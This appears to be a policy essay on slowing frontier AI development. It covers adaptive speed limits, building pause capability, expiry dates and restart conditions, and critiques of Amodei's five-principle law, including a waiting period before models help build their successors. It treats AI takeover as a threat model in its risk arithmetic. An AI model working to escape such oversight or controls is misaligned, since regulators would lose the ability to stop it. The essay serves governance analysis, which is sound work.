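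Society therefore expects to do at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. A tax doesn't guarantee this, because a firm that is optimistic enough would pay it and go ahead. An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that policies without this kind of guarantee can do very badly, in some cases with no limit on how badly, when the firm learns in the way that is worst for society.

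"Worst case" is narrower here than in maximin. It covers what the firm might know and want, while the regulator still uses expected value to decide how dangerous the technology is. A regulator who wrongly thinks a takeover unlikely would therefore set a loose limit, and applying the theorem would not correct the mistake. Gan's model instead deals with uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

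Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and would always give a regulator reason to continue it. A promise to lift a limit next June whatever happens fails the second condition, because the regulator would want to break it if tests in May went badly. A promise to keep the limit until somebody proves that AI is safe also fails it, because other evidence might justify lifting the limit sooner.

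The model has one firm and one regulator, and the only harm from waiting is that benefits arrive later. It leaves out rivals, wars and enforcers who refuse to leave. A regulator could include those dangers when choosing its preferred path, which would probably loosen the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo don't prove that their guarantee would hold with several competing firms. Their result is best understood as support for limits that change with the evidence, rather than for any particular speed.

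### Building the ability to stop

A limit can adapt only if someone can tighten it. Carlsmith distinguishes restraining AI now from "building the brakes", which means giving people the option to restrain it if they get stronger evidence that they must. He thinks the case for building the brakes is especially strong. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous enough to slow today can still support building them, just as employees could sign *Pacing the Frontier* without wanting a slowdown yet.

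Suppose that the government in the original case goes ahead at once but first builds the means to stop. This lowers the value of success by 1 and adds a 0.5% chance that somebody uses the new powers to entrench themselves. If we ignore any losses from later pauses, the means to stop are worth building if they let people catch and repair at least about 12% of the flaws that would otherwise lead to a takeover. If the chance of such abuse were 2%, that threshold would rise to about 37%.

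In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. According to Scientific American, the company loosely modeled this on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range missiles and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, notes that a pause would be convenient for a company whose existing products would keep earning billions of dollars.

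They may be right about Anthropic's motives, but a way to verify that a data centre has stopped training would be equally useful whoever asked for it. Motives matter more in deciding whether to slow or stop AI development, and a company that profits from that decision shouldn't make it alone.

Governments also have to be able to stop quickly enough. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and a dangerous model is one year away, governments that wait for a clear warning before negotiating cannot stop in time. To be ready, they would have to negotiate the treaty and test the inspections before anyone knew whether they would need either.

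### How a slowdown should end

A slowdown keeps both choices open if people can tighten it when the danger proves greater than they thought and end it when the danger proves smaller. Bans are usually easy to tighten but hard to end. For example, the Germans who expected a three-month nuclear moratorium had no agreed way to decide that it was over.

A limit with an expiry date ends unless officials renew it. Without an expiry date, a ban with a 3% chance of ending each year has about a 22% chance of lasting more than 50 years. If a limit instead expires every two years, and officials who no longer need it still renew it 80% of the time, it has only a 0.4% chance of lasting that long.

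But an expiry date can also end a limit too early. If the danger is real and lasts ten years, and the limit needs four renewals in that time, a 10% chance that the legislature fails to renew it each time means about a 34% chance that it lapses before the danger has passed. A sensible compromise is to let the limit expire but keep the inspections and reporting duties. Developers could go ahead, and governments could quickly restore the limit if they had to. This compromise is less suitable where people fear the power to inspect.

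The other way to end a slowdown is to decide in advance what conditions would justify restarting. Lifland, for example, says that the United States should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race. This condition gives China a reason to negotiate, but whoever is in office would have to judge whether China "seems determined," and they may be under pressure to resume.

A precise condition can be a mistake too. A very high fixed standard, such as the formal proof of safety that Carlsmith warns against demanding, doesn't account for the continuing dangers of waiting. Suppose that developers may resume only when the risk of takeover is below 1%. The risk is now 3%, and each further year of research lowers it by 0.3 points. Meanwhile, a secret project has a 1% chance each year of building superintelligence first, which would carry a 50% chance of takeover. The secret project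 adds almost half a point of risk a year, more than research removes, so developers should resume at 3%. If inspectors cut the project's chance of success to 0.2% a year, it would add only about 0.1 points, and developers should keep waiting.

Carlsmith therefore wants developers to earn approval level by level, under standards that people can revise if, for example, unapproved projects are catching up. He also expects a plan with no route to approval to attract less support.

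The danger of revisable standards is that companies will press officials to lower them. It would help to set the revision procedure in law while leaving the standards themselves open to change. The law could specify in advance what evidence counts, who judges it and how often, and require officials to publish their reasons whenever they change a standard.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, takes a similar approach to "if-then commitments", in which AI companies promise to take certain precautions if a model gains a certain ability. He worries that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but also that moving too slowly could leave high risks in place. He suggests issuing rough commitments early and revising them often, as software companies do with products. This is a good way to improve a precaution if people survive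 its failures, but if a standard meant to prevent an AI takeover fails, there might be no chance to revise it.

Pacing usually meets these requirements better than a pause, because officials can adjust it without having to stop or restart development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI development and resume later from a worse position. But he admits that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

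### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 is one of the most detailed attempts so far. He proposes a five-part law for frontier companies. The table assesses whether each part would help people stop and whether it would let them go ahead later. It draws on summaries in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

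| Principle | Does it help people stop? | Can developers go ahead later? | What its success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training and internal use, as well as before release | It gives them earlier warning | Yes | Who checks the assessments |
| Mandatory testing and auditing | Yes, because regulators could block releases, training and internal use | Yes, if they satisfy the regulator | What counts as unacceptable risk |
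| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | It gives them earlier warning | Yes | How much access companies really allow |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors | For 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it | Yes, once the wait ends | How readily the agency grants extensions |
| Capability thresholds that developers cannot pass without matching gains in safety | Yes | Only if they can meet the safety standard | Where the agency sets the thresholds |

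The assessments, tests and evaluators mostly create the means to slow AI. They take little time, and a government could drop them if they proved useless. Regulators who blocked a model would have to follow a defined administrative process, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. That requirement would help prevent them from blocking models without justification. HotAir's main complaint is that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with close ties to Anthropic. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself and barring anyone with a financial interest in the companies.

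The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, which expires automatically for each model unless the agency acts. It differs from Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit because it restricts when companies can take the next step, not how large that step is. A 90-day wait would allow about four major steps a year, of any size, and a company might avoid the wait entirely by making many improvements that were each too small to trigger it.

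The waiting period would probably not make the United States lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. Repeated waits could add up, although Lifland estimated the resulting delay at only about two months. The waiting period is therefore easy to reverse, partly because its effect is so small.

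The thresholds could do much more. Amodei prefers them to caps on computing power, but he proposes no values and would leave an agency to set them. If the agency revised them as evidence arrived, they would work much like an adaptive speed limit. If it set a safety standard that nobody could meet, they would amount to an indefinite pause, which Amodei says he opposes. The law should therefore require the agency to review the thresholds regularly and explain what a developer would have to show to pass them.

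OpenAI responded within hours with a similar idea: a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with the limit rising as safety methods improved. But UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts Amodei's plan with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would outlaw superintelligence permanently. A later Congress could repeal the law, but the bill is meant to rule out one of the two choices.

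Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan, including his view that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. His main criticism is that the principles would do little to constrain companies. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it takes seriously. The major companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He calls the promise of embedded evaluators excellent, but says companies have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

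The power to block a model would give the tests consequences, at least on paper. Mowshowitz's doubts still matter, because a regulator can use that power only if the reports, tests and evaluators provide strong enough evidence. If companies can game all three, the regulator will have no reliable way of knowing when to block a model.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone joined. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would discover this. Before training its next model, Anthropic could publish what test results would make it stop.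 This would make the promise much easier to check.
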